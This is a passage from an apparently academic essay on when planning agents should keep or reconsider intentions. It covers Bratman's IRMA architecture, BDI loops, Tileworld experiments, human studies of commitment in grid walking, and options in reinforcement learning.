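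$$0.55\times100-2=53$$

dollars on average. Once a push has failed, the block must be greasy, so a second push is worth only 8. Yet a complete policy would have to cover more than $10^{743}$ possible states of the player's knowledge. Pollock reports that none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the puzzle.

The puzzle also counts against part of Pollock's case, because it has an optimal plan and people find it. As Pollock explains, they succeed by ignoring states their plan will never lead to. A defender of MDPs can add that a program needn't store a whole policy if it works out each action when it needs it. But the program still has to look ahead far enough to find a good action, and in a large world it will usually have to act before it knows which action is best.

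### Improving the plans one already has

Pollock's alternative is to judge a new plan by what it adds to the plans that the agent has already adopted. He merges all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out into a master plan, $M$. This is much smaller than a universal plan. Thirty plans of ten steps each give a master plan with 300 instructions, while a universal plan would need at least $2^{300}$. For any change $C$ to the master plan, let $M\Delta C$ be the master plan after the change. The marginal expected value of the change is

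$$MEV(C,M)=EV(M\Delta C)-EV(M)$$

The change is rational if and only if this is positive. Pollock calls the theory locally global planning because the agent constructs small plans but judges them by their effect on the overall plan.

Suppose that on a clear day the rover plans to explore the ridge, worth 6, and to send its data home in the evening, worth 5. Its master plan is worth 11. It then considers exploring the crater instead, which is worth 10. The longer drive would drain the battery, and the rover couldn't send its data. The master plan would fall to 10, so the rover should reject the change. If it can also recharge at noon, which would reduce the plan's value by 1, the master plan would be worth $10-1+5=14$ with both changes, and the rover should make them together.

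Pollock asks the agent only to act on the best master plan it has found by the time it has to act, since it could go on looking for improvements forever. This resembles Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which an agent accepts an option that is good enough. But Pollock's agent should replace a good enough plan when it finds a better one, which a satisficer has no reason to do.

The rule doesn't entirely avoid the problem of longer plans. If a rover's master plan is just to explore the crater, the rule permits it to switch to exploring the ridge and photographing the sunset, since this raises the total from 10 to 11. Switching back to the crater and keeping the sunset would raise the total to 15, but the rover might have to leave before it found that plan. Pollock's suggestions for building such a planner make this mistake less likely. The rover would normally construct one small plan at a time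 and change several together only when they interfere with each other. It would then find that the sunset adds 5 to either trip and that switching to the ridge loses 4.

A master plan also records what the rover has settled, which an ordinary decision tree doesn't. If the rover has adopted a plan to visit the northern crater, replacing it with an equally good visit to the southern one has a marginal value of 0, so the rule doesn't permit the change. The rover therefore keeps to its plan without having to value steadfastness. This stability is weaker than the kind Bratman defends. The rover should change its plan as soon as it finds even a slight improvement, and the rule gives it no reason to avoid looking for one. Pollock acknowledges that a full theory must also explain how an agent selects the changes it considers. Without that explanation, the rover could spend the whole morning at the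 fork checking small improvements to its route and miss the clear weather.

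## Software agents in Tileworld and when to reconsider a plan

Pollock's rover might keep looking for a better plan until the clear weather had passed. Bratman worked on this problem in 1988 with David Israel and Martha Pollack of SRI International (Pollack is not the John Pollock of the rover). They designed an agent that dismisses most new options without weighing them. The design later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture).

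### A filter with an override

An IRMA agent stores its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted. It also has a library of recipes, which list what various actions achieve under various conditions. A recipe for replacing a screen is only a piece of knowledge, and the agent can have it without intending to replace anything. New options then go through these steps:

1. The agent looks for ways to fill in its partial plans. It also looks for opportunities and threats when its surroundings change. Both searches produce options.
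2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the adopted plans. Options that fit go straight to step 4.
3. An override mechanism checks each option that doesn't fit against a list of conditions, such as "saves an expensive part". The agent discards the option unless it meets one of them.
4. The agent weighs the options that remain. If one of them clashes with an existing intention, the agent weighs the two against each other.
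5. If a new option wins, it becomes an intention and joins the plans, where it helps to filter later options.

The traveller who had arranged to meet a friend would discard the afternoon limousine at step 3, unless the presence of a possible employer on board satisfied one of the override conditions. The override would only make him reconsider his plan, and he might still decide to meet his friend.

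The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than step 4. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A filter this simple will sometimes let through an option that clashes with a plan, or block one that fits.

They illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a terminal's display by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along. Each row of the table describes a different situation Rosie might find on arrival.

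| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Rosie turns it up, which saves far more than the thinking took |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Rosie repairs it, but the thinking took more than the repair saved |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, so the thinking gained nothing |
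| A spare tube, worse than the new one | No | Rosie loses nothing |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile improvement |
| A spare tube, slightly better but slow to compare | No | Rosie saves time worth more than the better tube |

Ideally, Rosie would reconsider only when the contrast is off or when a better tube is easy to compare. Bratman and colleagues argue that no architecture can guarantee this. An agent that reconsidered only when it would lead to a worthwhile change might as well skip reconsidering and make the change.

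A designer can therefore reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there might be a way to avoid using one, although this will sometimes waste time on a tube that is about to fail. If two tubes hardly differ, Rosie should ignore the spare, even though the spare will sometimes be better. An agent might also adjust its own override, making it stricter after too much fruitless thinking and looser after too many missed opportunities.

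### The BDI loop and persistent goals

IRMA is a BDI architecture, but much later work on BDI agents did without the override mechanism, as Cariani (2024) notes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give a typical loop, which in outline is:

```
repeat:
    observe the world and update beliefs
    if reconsider(beliefs, intentions):
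        generate options
        choose intentions from among them
        if the current plan no longer suits: make a new plan
    if any of the plan remains: carry out its next step
```

The function `reconsider` determines how firmly this agent keeps to its intentions. If it always returns "true", the agent deliberates before every step. If it returns "false" until the plan is finished, the agent follows the plan regardless of what it observes. The loop works with either version, so the programmer has to choose.

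Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a well-known formal account of commitment in 1990. On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal that $p$ if it

- believes that $p$ is false now,
- has the goal that $p$ be true later, and
- will keep this goal until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to do the action, believing just beforehand that it is about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing the action by accident. An intention is therefore a kind of persistent goal rather than a separate basic state of mind.

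The main difficulty with this account concerns side effects. Let $B$ be the set of futures that the agent believes possible, and let $G$ be the futures among these that it chooses. The agent has $p$ as a goal if $p$ is true in every future in $G$. Now suppose that a patient wants a dentist to fill his tooth and believes that the filling will hurt. If $p$ is the set of futures in which he gets the filling and $q$ the set in which he feels pain, then

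$$G\subseteq B,\quad G\subseteq p,\quad B\cap p\subseteq q\quad\text{imply}\quad G\subseteq q$$

So the patient has the goal of feeling pain. Cohen and Levesque answered that this goal isn't persistent. If he learned of a painless drill, he would drop the goal, even though he hadn't felt any pain yet and could still feel it. On their account, he therefore doesn't intend the pain.

This answer works only if he might change his mind about the drill. If he remains sure that the filling will hurt, and keeps his goal until the dentist has finished, he also has the goal of feeling pain until he believes he has felt it. The pain then meets every condition for a persistent goal. Bratman's test for side effects gives a better result, because the patient, like the marathon runner with her shoes, doesn't look for ways to bring about the pain.

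A persistent goal is also very rigid, since an agent cannot drop it just because something better turns up. Cohen and Levesque therefore also defined a weaker kind of goal, which an agent may drop when it no longer believes in some further reason for having it. A programmer then has to decide which reasons to include, so the problem of when to reconsider remains.

### Holes that appear and vanish

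In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated world to test different answers. Tileworld is a square grid with obstacles, loose tiles and holes. Each hole covers one or more cells and carries a score. The agent moves horizontally or vertically and pushes tiles into the holes. When it has filled every cell of a hole, it earns the score, and the hole and its tiles disappear. Other holes appear and vanish at unpredictable times. The setup is a simplified model of a robot delivering messages around an office.

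One of their agents chooses a hole $h$ by estimating how many points it offers for the distance involved. If the agent is at $a$ and the hole needs $n$ tiles, at positions $t_1$ to $t_n$, the estimate is

$$LV(h)=\frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

The distance from the hole to each tile counts twice because the agent has to travel roughly that distance to fetch the tile and again to push it back. Suppose a 5-point hole is six steps away and needs one tile, which is two steps from the hole. Its estimate is $5/(6+4)=0.5$. A 3-point hole that is two steps away, with a tile one step from it, has an estimate of $3/(2+2)=0.75$, so the agent chooses the 3-point hole.

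Once the agent has chosen a hole, its override compares only the points each hole is worth. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth over $v$ points more than the current one, where the experimenter sets $v$. With $v=1$, an agent on its way to a 5-point hole will reconsider for a new 7-point hole but will ignore a 6-point hole right beside it. If $v$ is low enough, every new hole makes the agent reconsider.

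Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. They compared agents that replan at different intervals. A "cautious" agent deliberates at every step, and a "bold" one doesn't deliberate again until it has completed its current plan. Between them is an agent that replans after a fixed number of steps. When the world changed slowly, bold agents scored best because they wasted no time on rethinking. When it changed very fast, cautious agents scored best. (Cariani prefers "stubborn" to "bold", since boldness might equally consist in changing one's plans often.)

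A simplified calculation shows how the speed of planning affects this result. Suppose that each hole is eight steps away, that planning takes $c$ ticks of the clock, and that a fraction $f$ of holes vanish just after the agent's first step. An agent discovers that its hole has gone only when it next plans or when it arrives. The number of ticks it spends on each attempt is then:

| When the agent replans | If the hole stays | If the hole vanishes |
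|---|---|---|
| Only on arrival | $c+8$ | $c+8$ |
| Every four steps | $2c+8$ | $c+4$ |
| Every step | $8c+8$ | $c+1$ |

All three agents fill the same share of holes, so the one with the shortest average attempt scores fastest. If planning takes one tick, it is best to replan only on arrival when fewer than 20 per cent of holes vanish, every four steps from there up to about 67 per cent, and at every step above that. If planning takes four ticks, these thresholds rise to 50 and 89 per cent. Slower planning therefore favours firmer commitment at the same rate of change. The calculation leaves out the possibility that better holes might appear on the way, which would favour replanning more often.

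### Reconsidering as a choice

A designer who sets the interval in advance has to guess how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge instead wanted the agent to choose while it is running. They adapted a model by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, which treats thinking as one of the agent's possible actions. The agent's default is to carry out the next step of its current plan, and its only alternative is to deliberate. It estimates

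$$\text{value of deliberating}=\text{expected gain}-\text{cost of the time}$$

and deliberates if the result is positive.

Suppose replanning itself lowers the agent's utility by 1 and has a 0.1 probability of revealing an option worth 5 more than the current plan. The expected gain is $0.1\times5=0.5$, so replanning loses 0.5 on average and the agent should carry on. If the probability is 0.4, the expected gain is 2 and replanning gains 1 on average. The agent should replan whenever the probability is above $1/5$.

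A fixed policy can't make use of this difference. Suppose that the probability is 0.4 a third of the time and 0.1 the rest of the time. An agent that always replans gains

$$\tfrac13\times1+\tfrac23\times(-0.5)=0$$

on average, which is no better than never replanning. An agent that replans only when the probability is 0.4 gains a third of a point each time the question arises. Schut and Wooldridge report that their agent did outperform agents with fixed policies in Tileworld.

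The selective agent has to know the probability, though. If working it out reduced the agent's gain by 0.5 each time, its average gain would fall from about 0.33 to −0.17, which is worse than under either fixed policy. Savage's worry about an endless regress also applies, since the agent could next ask whether to work out the probability. Schut and Wooldridge stop the regress by assuming that the agent already knows how its environment tends to change, and that these tendencies stay the same. They also have the agent judge each round of thinking only by its immediate benefit. These are large assumptions for an agent in an unfamiliar world.

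### How much of stability this explains

In Tileworld, a stable plan is useful mostly because deliberation takes time. The agent can keep to its plan because it would probably lose more than it gained by stopping to think, and it needn't treat the plan itself as a further reason to act.

Bratman includes such costs in his account of reasonable stability, but he doesn't think people normally calculate them. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may arrive to find that tickets cost more than she expected, or may hear of a string quartet playing nearby. She can still carry out her plan, but she now has some reason to reconsider it. Whether she does usually depends on habit, and Bratman requires only that her habits work well enough in the long run, not that they be the best possible.

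He also counts losses other than the time spent thinking. If she has booked dinner near the theatre, changing her mind will mean planning dinner again. Suppose this makes the loss from reconsidering 3 instead of 1. Then even a probability of 0.4 isn't enough to justify reconsidering, because the expected gain is only 2. A designer can include other people's arrangements in the same way, for example by adding the time a colleague would spend waiting for a robot that had changed its route.

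A defender of utility maximisation can therefore explain much of the stability of intentions by treating "carry on without thinking" as one of the agent's options. But the agent has that option only if it has stored a plan to carry on with. In Schut and Wooldridge's program, the default action is the first step of the plan the agent has already adopted. The calculation determines how long to keep an intention, but the agent still has to form and store one.

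The time spent thinking also doesn't explain why Karl should refuse the second glass of wine. He could reconsider in a few seconds, but he might reach the wrong answer. A modeller could count this risk as another disadvantage of thinking, but only after choosing between Karl's two rankings.

Bratman judges people's habits by their overall results only within limits, to avoid the charge of "rule-worship". He conjectures that dropping these limits may be more suitable for designing artificial planners. This is plausible for Rosie, whose designer wants the override that works best over thousands of repairs and doesn't have to justify each decision to Rosie. It is less clear for an AI system that can examine its own habits and ask whether to follow them in a particular case.

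### Cariani's test for reopening a question

Cariani returns to the 1988 filter and override and asks what the override should measure. Pollack and Ringuette's comparison of points is too closely tied to their game. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as early as possible. It has 99 and is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears nearby. The new hole would get it to 100 sooner, but an override that compares points will never make the agent consider it.

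Cariani objects to repairing the filter by having the agent compare how desirable the two options are overall and reconsider if the difference exceeds some threshold. He argues that an agent that works out the overall desirability of both options has already done most of the deliberation the filter was supposed to avoid. The threshold would also have to depend on the scale used for desirability, which he considers a minor problem.

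He also criticises accounts that treat reconsideration as reasoning about reasoning. His main target is a later Tileworld agent by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons, which compares the distance to its chosen hole with

$$\frac{\text{average distance to any location on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes}}$$

and reconsiders unless this ratio is larger. Suppose its hole is three steps away and the average distance is six. With one new hole the ratio is 6 and the agent carries on, but with three it is 2 and the agent reconsiders. The test ignores how much the new holes are worth and how near they are. Cariani adds that it is just a simple test of the environment, so describing it as a higher level of reasoning explains nothing. This seems right about the label, but a rough test may still work well. It also doesn't count against the general method in Schut and Wooldridge's earlier paper,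 which does estimate the value of thinking.

Cariani's own proposal is to compare the *determinants* of desirability, meaning the separate factors that make an option more or less attractive, such as a hole's points and its distance. The agent uses only the factors it can learn at little or no cost. If $d_i(x)$ is how well option $x$ does on factor $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for that factor, the agent reconsiders when, for at least one $i$,

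$$d_i(\text{new option})-d_i(\text{current intention})>\tau_i$$

Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole and a 7-point hole appears. If its threshold for points is 1, it reconsiders. If the threshold is 3, it carries on unless the new hole is much closer. An agent that wants to reach 100 points can add that goal as a factor, so it will notice the nearby 1-point hole.

In Cariani's account, an agent compares a new option only with an intention that answers the same question, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent has no intention on that question, it doesn't deliberate about the option until the question comes up in the ordinary course of planning. The agent also needn't use these factors when it deliberates. It might have a complicated utility function and a rough model of that function, and use the model only to decide when to reconsider.

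This test takes little computation because the agent never has to combine the factors, but for the same reason it will miss some good options. Suppose the thresholds are 2 points and 2 steps, and the new hole is worth 2 points more and is 2 steps closer. The hole is better in both respects, but the agent ignores it because it doesn't exceed either threshold. The agent will also reconsider its plan when a 9-point hole appears on the far side of the grid, even if that hole is obviously too far away.

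Cariani expects mistakes of this kind, since a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. The important question is how often they happen, which he leaves to future simulations. A designer would also have to choose the thresholds, presumably by estimating the gains and losses from reconsidering. Utility maximisation would then guide the design of the override, while the agent would apply a simple rule.

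### BDI agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the agents that AI companies released in 2025 and 2026 use large language models instead of a BDI loop. Researchers still study how BDI agents should revise their plans. In *GROVE*, for example, Leask models a BDI agent's revisions as constraints and preferences on the possible ways of carrying out its plans. The two approaches could also be combined. Cariani suggests that a neural network might supply the factors that his override compares, so that the designer would not have to list them by hand.

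An agent's need for an override depends on whether deliberation still takes a lot of computation. Cariani argued that it does outside simple worlds like Tileworld, such as in deciding when to change the subject in a conversation or planning how to complete a half-written script. Language models can now do both without a separate planning module. But each round of reasoning still takes computing time, so the designer of such an agent also has to decide when it should stop and rethink.

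## People and a utility-maximising program walking to two restaurants

The designers of the Tileworld agents could set how firmly their programs kept to a plan, but psychologists have to measure this in people. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave people and a utility-maximising program the same task of walking to one of two equally good restaurants. This is the problem of Buridan's ass, except that something may push the walker off course on the way.

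Participants used the arrow keys to move a hungry character around a grid of 15 by 15 cells. Both restaurants were the same number of steps away, about ten on average. The researchers asked participants to reach either one as quickly and in as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for efficiency, and never mentioned intentions or commitment. They warned participants that at each step, random drift had a 10 per cent chance of carrying the character into the wrong neighbouring cell.

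The program treated the grid as an MDP. It preferred whichever restaurant it could reach in fewer steps, and it chose at random between equally good moves. Since people make slips, the researchers also gave it some chance of choosing a worse move.

### A drift in the last round

Fifty students played ten rounds each. The drifts were random in the first nine rounds, but in the last round the researchers chose when one happened and in which direction. They waited until the player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the character one cell the opposite way. Suppose both restaurants were six steps away when the player stepped left. After the drift, the left restaurant is seven steps away and the right one five, so anyone who wants to take the fewest steps should now go right.

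Of the 50 students, 35 still went to their original restaurant, while the program did so in none of its 50 simulations. Some of the random drifts in earlier rounds had similar effects by chance. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the final drift left the two restaurants equally far away.

| The original restaurant after the drift | People who kept to it | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Farther than the other (arranged) | 35 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
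| Worse than the other (by chance) | 12 of 14 rounds | 0 of 10 rounds |
| Equally far (by chance) | 30 of 41 rounds | 26 of 52 rounds |
| Equally far (arranged, second experiment) | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The program's zeros follow from the reward that the researchers gave it. They confirm that the drift worked as intended, and the comparison shows that people were doing something other than minimising steps. The ties are more useful for the dispute about intention. When the restaurants are equally far away, distance gives no reason to keep to the original one or to switch. People's earlier choice of restaurant still affected what they did after the reason for preferring it had gone.

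Cheng and colleagues also found that people who took longer to reveal their choice were more likely to keep to it. Each extra step before the revealing move raised the odds of keeping to it by about 22 per cent. They suggest that longer deliberation produces a firmer commitment. But some of the effect may be mechanical, because their analysis included the random rounds, and someone who reveals a choice late has fewer steps left in which a drift could disrupt it.

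### Closing off an option

The second experiment also included maps on which barriers formed a crossroads. One path led to only one of the restaurants, and the other could lead to either. The paths were equally short, so a maximiser had no reason to prefer one, and the program chose each about half the time.

People's choices depended on how far they had already walked. They took the closed path 65 per cent of the time when they reached the crossroads after two steps, and 86 per cent of the time when they reached it after four. When the crossroads was at or just beyond the starting point, they slightly favoured the other path, but the difference could have been due to chance.

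The second pattern was clearer when the experiment was repeated online with 61 people. Those who met the crossroads after four steps took the closed path 64 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for those who started at it. Half of the participants saw almost the same maps, but with both restaurants moved one cell across and one cell up or down so that neither path closed anything off. This half showed no preference, so the other half were probably not reacting to the shape of the barriers.

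People seem to keep both restaurants available until they have chosen one, and then prefer a route that removes the alternative. Cheng and colleagues call the later preference "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The walkers bound themselves even though, in this game, changing their minds would have done them no harm.

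A side effect of self-binding is that other people can predict where the walker is going. The researchers wrote a program that watches a series of moves and infers the goal by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{moves})\propto P(\text{moves}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

This observer identified people's destinations several steps sooner than the MDP program's. Bratman had argued that intentions help others predict what we will do, and people's intentions had that effect here even though nobody was watching them.

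### The next dot

A third experiment tested partial plans. Twenty people played a game like Pac-Man in which they ate as many dots as they could. The screen always showed two dots. When a player ate one, a new dot appeared somewhere else, so the next choice was between the new dot and the old one. A player who had already planned to eat the old dot next should tend to favour it, even though the new one might be nearer.

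Players favoured the old dot. When the two dots were equally far away, they chose the old one more often than chance and set off towards it about 50 milliseconds sooner than towards a new one. They chose the old dot 17 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one, compared with 4 per cent for a new dot that was five steps farther away than the old one.

The curve that the researchers fitted to these choices allows us to express the preference in steps. If the old dot is $d$ steps closer than the new one, the log odds of choosing it are

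$$0.47+0.56\,d$$

The odds are even when this is zero, at $d\approx-0.84$, so a typical player was willing to walk a little under one extra step for the dot that was already there. The plan affected players' choices, but much less than distance did.

In *The development of commitment* (2023), Zhai, Cheng and colleagues gave a shorter version of the game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. The six-year-olds chose the old dot 56.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as adults (56.5 per cent). The five-year-olds chose it only 44.2 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence that they preferred new dots. Children who did better on a separate attention test, which measured how well they held a cue in mind and prepared for what came next, also kept to the old dot more often (the correlation was 0.40). Children understand other people's intentions years before this age, so committing to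 a plan seems to require something more, perhaps control over attention.

### With someone else in the room

If intentions help people to coordinate, having company might strengthen them. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues reported that it does in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* (2024). For a fuller account with numbers, *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (2025), they repeated the arranged drift in four settings with 50 people in each.

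| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Playing beside a program they took for a person | 88% |
| Playing beside another person | 92% |
| Playing alone while someone in the room read a book | 86% |

The figure for people playing alone was 70 per cent in 2023. With groups of 50, chance could easily account for the difference, but the lower figure is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

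The researchers told people playing side by side that their games were independent and that it didn't matter if both went to the same restaurant. Even so, the two players went to different restaurants in 70 per cent of rounds when one was the program and 66 per cent when both were people. When the program revealed its destination first, people usually chose the other restaurant. In the few rounds where a person revealed a destination first, there was no clear sign of avoidance. People seem to treat a visible intention as a claim on the restaurant, like a driver's claim on the parking space she is approaching.

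According to the 2024 abstract, an observer made people commit sooner, but according to the 2025 manuscript, the person with the book had no effect on when they revealed their destination. In both reports, playing beside someone delayed commitment.

### A bias or a saving of effort

In the arranged drift, people who kept to their restaurant took two more steps than they needed to. This may simply be a bias, like continuing a failing project because one has already spent money on it. The comparison isn't exact, because the steps before the revealing move had brought the player equally close to both restaurants and so were not an investment in one of them.

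Another explanation is that people were avoiding mental effort. A player who switches has to abandon one route and work out another, which may be more trouble than two key presses. Cheng and colleagues take this explanation seriously but see two problems with it. The grid in the first experiment had no barriers, so there was very little to work out. At the crossroads, a player has to think to notice which path is closed, and picking one at random would be easier.

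The person reading a book in the corner is a further problem, because their presence doesn't make the restaurants harder to compare. Company might distract people and make thinking take more effort, but then they should also have played worse in the nine random rounds, and they didn't.

Another possible explanation is that some of the 35 noticed the drift too late. A player tapping the same key quickly may press it once more before noticing, and that single press makes the restaurants equally far away again. The two steps are then lost whichever restaurant the player chooses, so some players may have kept to one that was no longer worse by the time they thought about it. Such a slip wouldn't explain the choices at the crossroads, or why people started sooner towards the old dot.

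None of these explanations would establish that rationality requires people to persevere. The 15 students who switched did better at the assigned task. Bratman's norm of stability mainly concerns cases where nothing relevant has changed, and a drift that makes one restaurant two steps farther than the other is a relevant change. Someone like Raz, who thinks that a past decision gives no reason to carry it out, could accept all the results of these studies. The studies support the separate claim that people have a state that settles a choice and then persists, and that a list of the distances doesn't include this state.

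### Options and when to interrupt them

The program in these experiments chose each step afresh, but not all programs that maximise reward do so. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, researchers often use *options*, courses of action that last for several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) set out the idea in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has three parts: the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability that it ends in each state.

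"Walk to the left restaurant" could be an option. The agent can start this option anywhere on the grid, each step takes the agent closer to the restaurant, and the option ends on arrival. While the option is running, the agent's next move depends on both the option and the agent's location. Two agents in the same cell may walk in opposite directions because they started different options. The agent therefore stores something that functions partly as an intention.

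It doesn't follow that the agent should let the option run to the end. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected return from continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return from choosing an option afresh there. Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that if an agent interrupts its option whenever

$$Q(s,o)<V(s)$$

its expected return never falls, whatever state it starts from, and it rises wherever there is some chance of such an interruption. The reasoning is simple. Up to the first interruption nothing changes. At that point the agent exchanges a continuation for something worth more, and any later interruption can only add to the gain.

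After the arranged drift, continuing to the left restaurant takes seven steps and choosing afresh takes five. If each step has a reward of $-1$, then $Q=-7$ and $V=-5$, so the agent should interrupt. The theorem counts against the view that commitment as such is good for an agent, but it assumes that the agent knows both values and can compare them and switch without penalty.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2018) dropped the last assumption in *When Waiting Is Not an Option*. Programs that learn their own options have a tendency to learn ones that stop after almost every step, since by the theorem there is nothing to lose from choosing again. Harb and colleagues therefore charged the agent an amount $\eta$ whenever it ended an option and had to choose. It then does best to interrupt only when

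$$Q(s,o)<V(s)-\eta$$

If $\eta$ is 3, switching restaurants has a value of $-5-3=-8$, which is worse than $-7$, so the agent keeps going left. If $\eta$ is 1, the value of switching is $-6$ and the agent turns round. In tests on Atari games, a larger $\eta$ led to longer options. This penalty can represent the time it takes to choose, much like the penalty for deliberation in Schut and Wooldridge's agents.

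A defender of utility maximisation can say that the 35 students were maximising utility, with a penalty of more than two steps for changing course. This explains the arranged drift, but the dot game needs a different penalty, because its players gave up less than one step to keep to their plan. Perhaps the penalty should be lower there, since players had not yet taken a step towards the old dot. The penalty would also have to rise when somebody sits down in the room with a book. The modeller can allow for all this, but then most of the explanation lies in whatever sets the penalty.

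The choice at the crossroads is harder to explain, because a penalty for switching doesn't favour the closed path. A player who has chosen a restaurant can walk to it along either path without switching. The modeller could add that on the open path the player might be tempted to reconsider, and would be penalised for it. This also partly explains the earlier preference for keeping both restaurants available, because a player who has not yet chosen has no decision to protect, and would be wise to wait if changing course later will be penalised.

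### Does planning come after intention?

Reinforcement learning also provides a more direct criticism of Bratman. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, criticises the order in which he places deliberation, intention and planning. According to the abstract, Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and switches the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means.

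The alternative is that planning *is* the simulation of what future decisions would lead to, using a model of the environment. In a typical experiment, people make a first choice that affects, with some probability, which second choice they will face. Suppose that going left leads to room X with probability 0.7 and to room Y otherwise, and that going right reverses these chances. If the best option in X is worth 10 and the best in Y is worth 2, then

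$$\text{left}=0.7\times10+0.3\times2=7.6,\qquad \text{right}=0.3\times10+0.7\times2=4.4$$

If the prize in X then falls to 0, going left is worth 0.6 and going right 1.4, so an agent that simulates both stages changes its *first* choice. People often change their first choice in the same way, so they must have thought about the later steps before settling on it. According to the abstract, this means that planning is deliberation, that an intention can at best form at the same time, and that agents select ends and means together. Options let the agent simulate at different levels of detail, from getting a drink down to the angle of the reaching arm.

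A planning theorist can accept the experiments and answer that "planning" here covers two activities. Bratman's traveller may well check that he can reach the airport before he decides to fly, and he chooses between the cab and the bus afterwards. The simulations belong to the first activity and don't show that the second is missing. An agent that has simulated a whole trip can still store the result and work from it later.

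The walkers' behaviour also gives some support to the planning theorist's view. A simulation gives two equally distant restaurants equal values every time, but people usually kept to the one they had already chosen. Real journeys are also too long for anyone to simulate every step before deciding to go.

The criticism succeeds against the view that people first choose an end and only then think about means. Finding out that the means take too much time, money or effort is one of the most common reasons for giving up an end. But Bratman's more important claim is that a settled intention narrows what the agent considers next, which can be true even if the agent had already thought about many of the means.

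### Agents with "will"

Programs can also gain from refusing to recalculate when other agents are involved. Huang, Ling and colleagues, in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), define a "willed" agent as one that picks a target and then always takes the step that it expects to bring it closest. If $D(s')$ is the distance from the next state to the target, the agent chooses

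$$\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[D(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

Rewards don't appear in this formula. Once the agent has a target, it ignores any change in the target's reward or in the penalties for reaching it. If a wall blocks the way and every detour would first take it farther from the target, it stays where it is, whereas a person with an intention in Bratman's sense would look for another way to get there.

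The researchers put such agents into a stag hunt, a game in which several hunters can catch a stag together or each can catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag without enough help gets nothing. Suppose hunting the stag is worth $5x$ when a proportion $x$ of the population hunts it, and a hare is always worth 2. The stag is the better choice only if $x$ is above 0.4. If everyone starts with hares, no maximiser has a reason to change. But if 45 per cent of hunters are willed and pursue the stag regardless, the maximisers do better by joining them, and the whole population ends up hunting stags.

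In simulations with 20 agents on a grid, the benefit of willed agents depended on how many hunters it took to catch a stag. When it took two, willed agents reduced the group's payoff, because the maximisers could already coordinate and the willed agents' stubbornness interfered. When it took three or four, a few willed agents helped but too many did harm. When it took five or six, each additional willed agent helped. When it took seven or more, only a large number of willed agents made a difference.

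In the mixed groups that a search program found to be best overall, the agents with the strongest wills usually earned less than the more flexible ones. So the model shows why a group would want some stubborn members, but not why each member would want to be stubborn.

One further simulation bears more directly on whether an agent should reconsider. The agents chose their own targets by calculating expected rewards, and the researchers varied how often the agents recalculated. Catching a stag took four hunters. The table shows the group's payoff as a share of the maximum.

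| How often the agents recalculate | Smaller stag reward (10) | Larger stag reward (50) |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 0.607 | 0.716 |
| At every second step | 0.577 | 0.700 |
| At every tenth step | 0.505 | 0.724 |
| Only at the start | 0.510 | 0.782 |

Agents that planned once and never reconsidered did best with the larger reward, but with the smaller one they did much worse than agents that recalculated at every step. To explain the first result, Huang and colleagues say that constant recalculation makes agents too sensitive to noise, so they abandon a joint hunt too early. They conclude that the result "empirically validates" McClennen's resolute choice.

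That claim is too strong. The result doesn't contradict the interruption theorem, which is about a single agent that knows the true values of its options. These agents estimated values from 15 simulated runs, and in each run they assumed that the other hunters would keep to their targets whatever the agent did. This assumption leads an agent to underestimate how much its own persistence encourages others to join. McClennen's resolute chooser sticks to a plan even though a correct comparison now favours leaving it. By contrast, the hunters who planned once may have done better only because they avoided a series of incorrect comparisons.

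## A coffee robot and intentions inferred from utility

Cheng and colleagues looked for intentions by pushing walkers off course and watching whether they still headed for the same restaurant. Researchers can also give an agent the outcome it was pursuing and watch whether it stops. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on this second idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. For example, someone who waters her plants intends to make them grow, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

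### A burned garage and a cup of coffee

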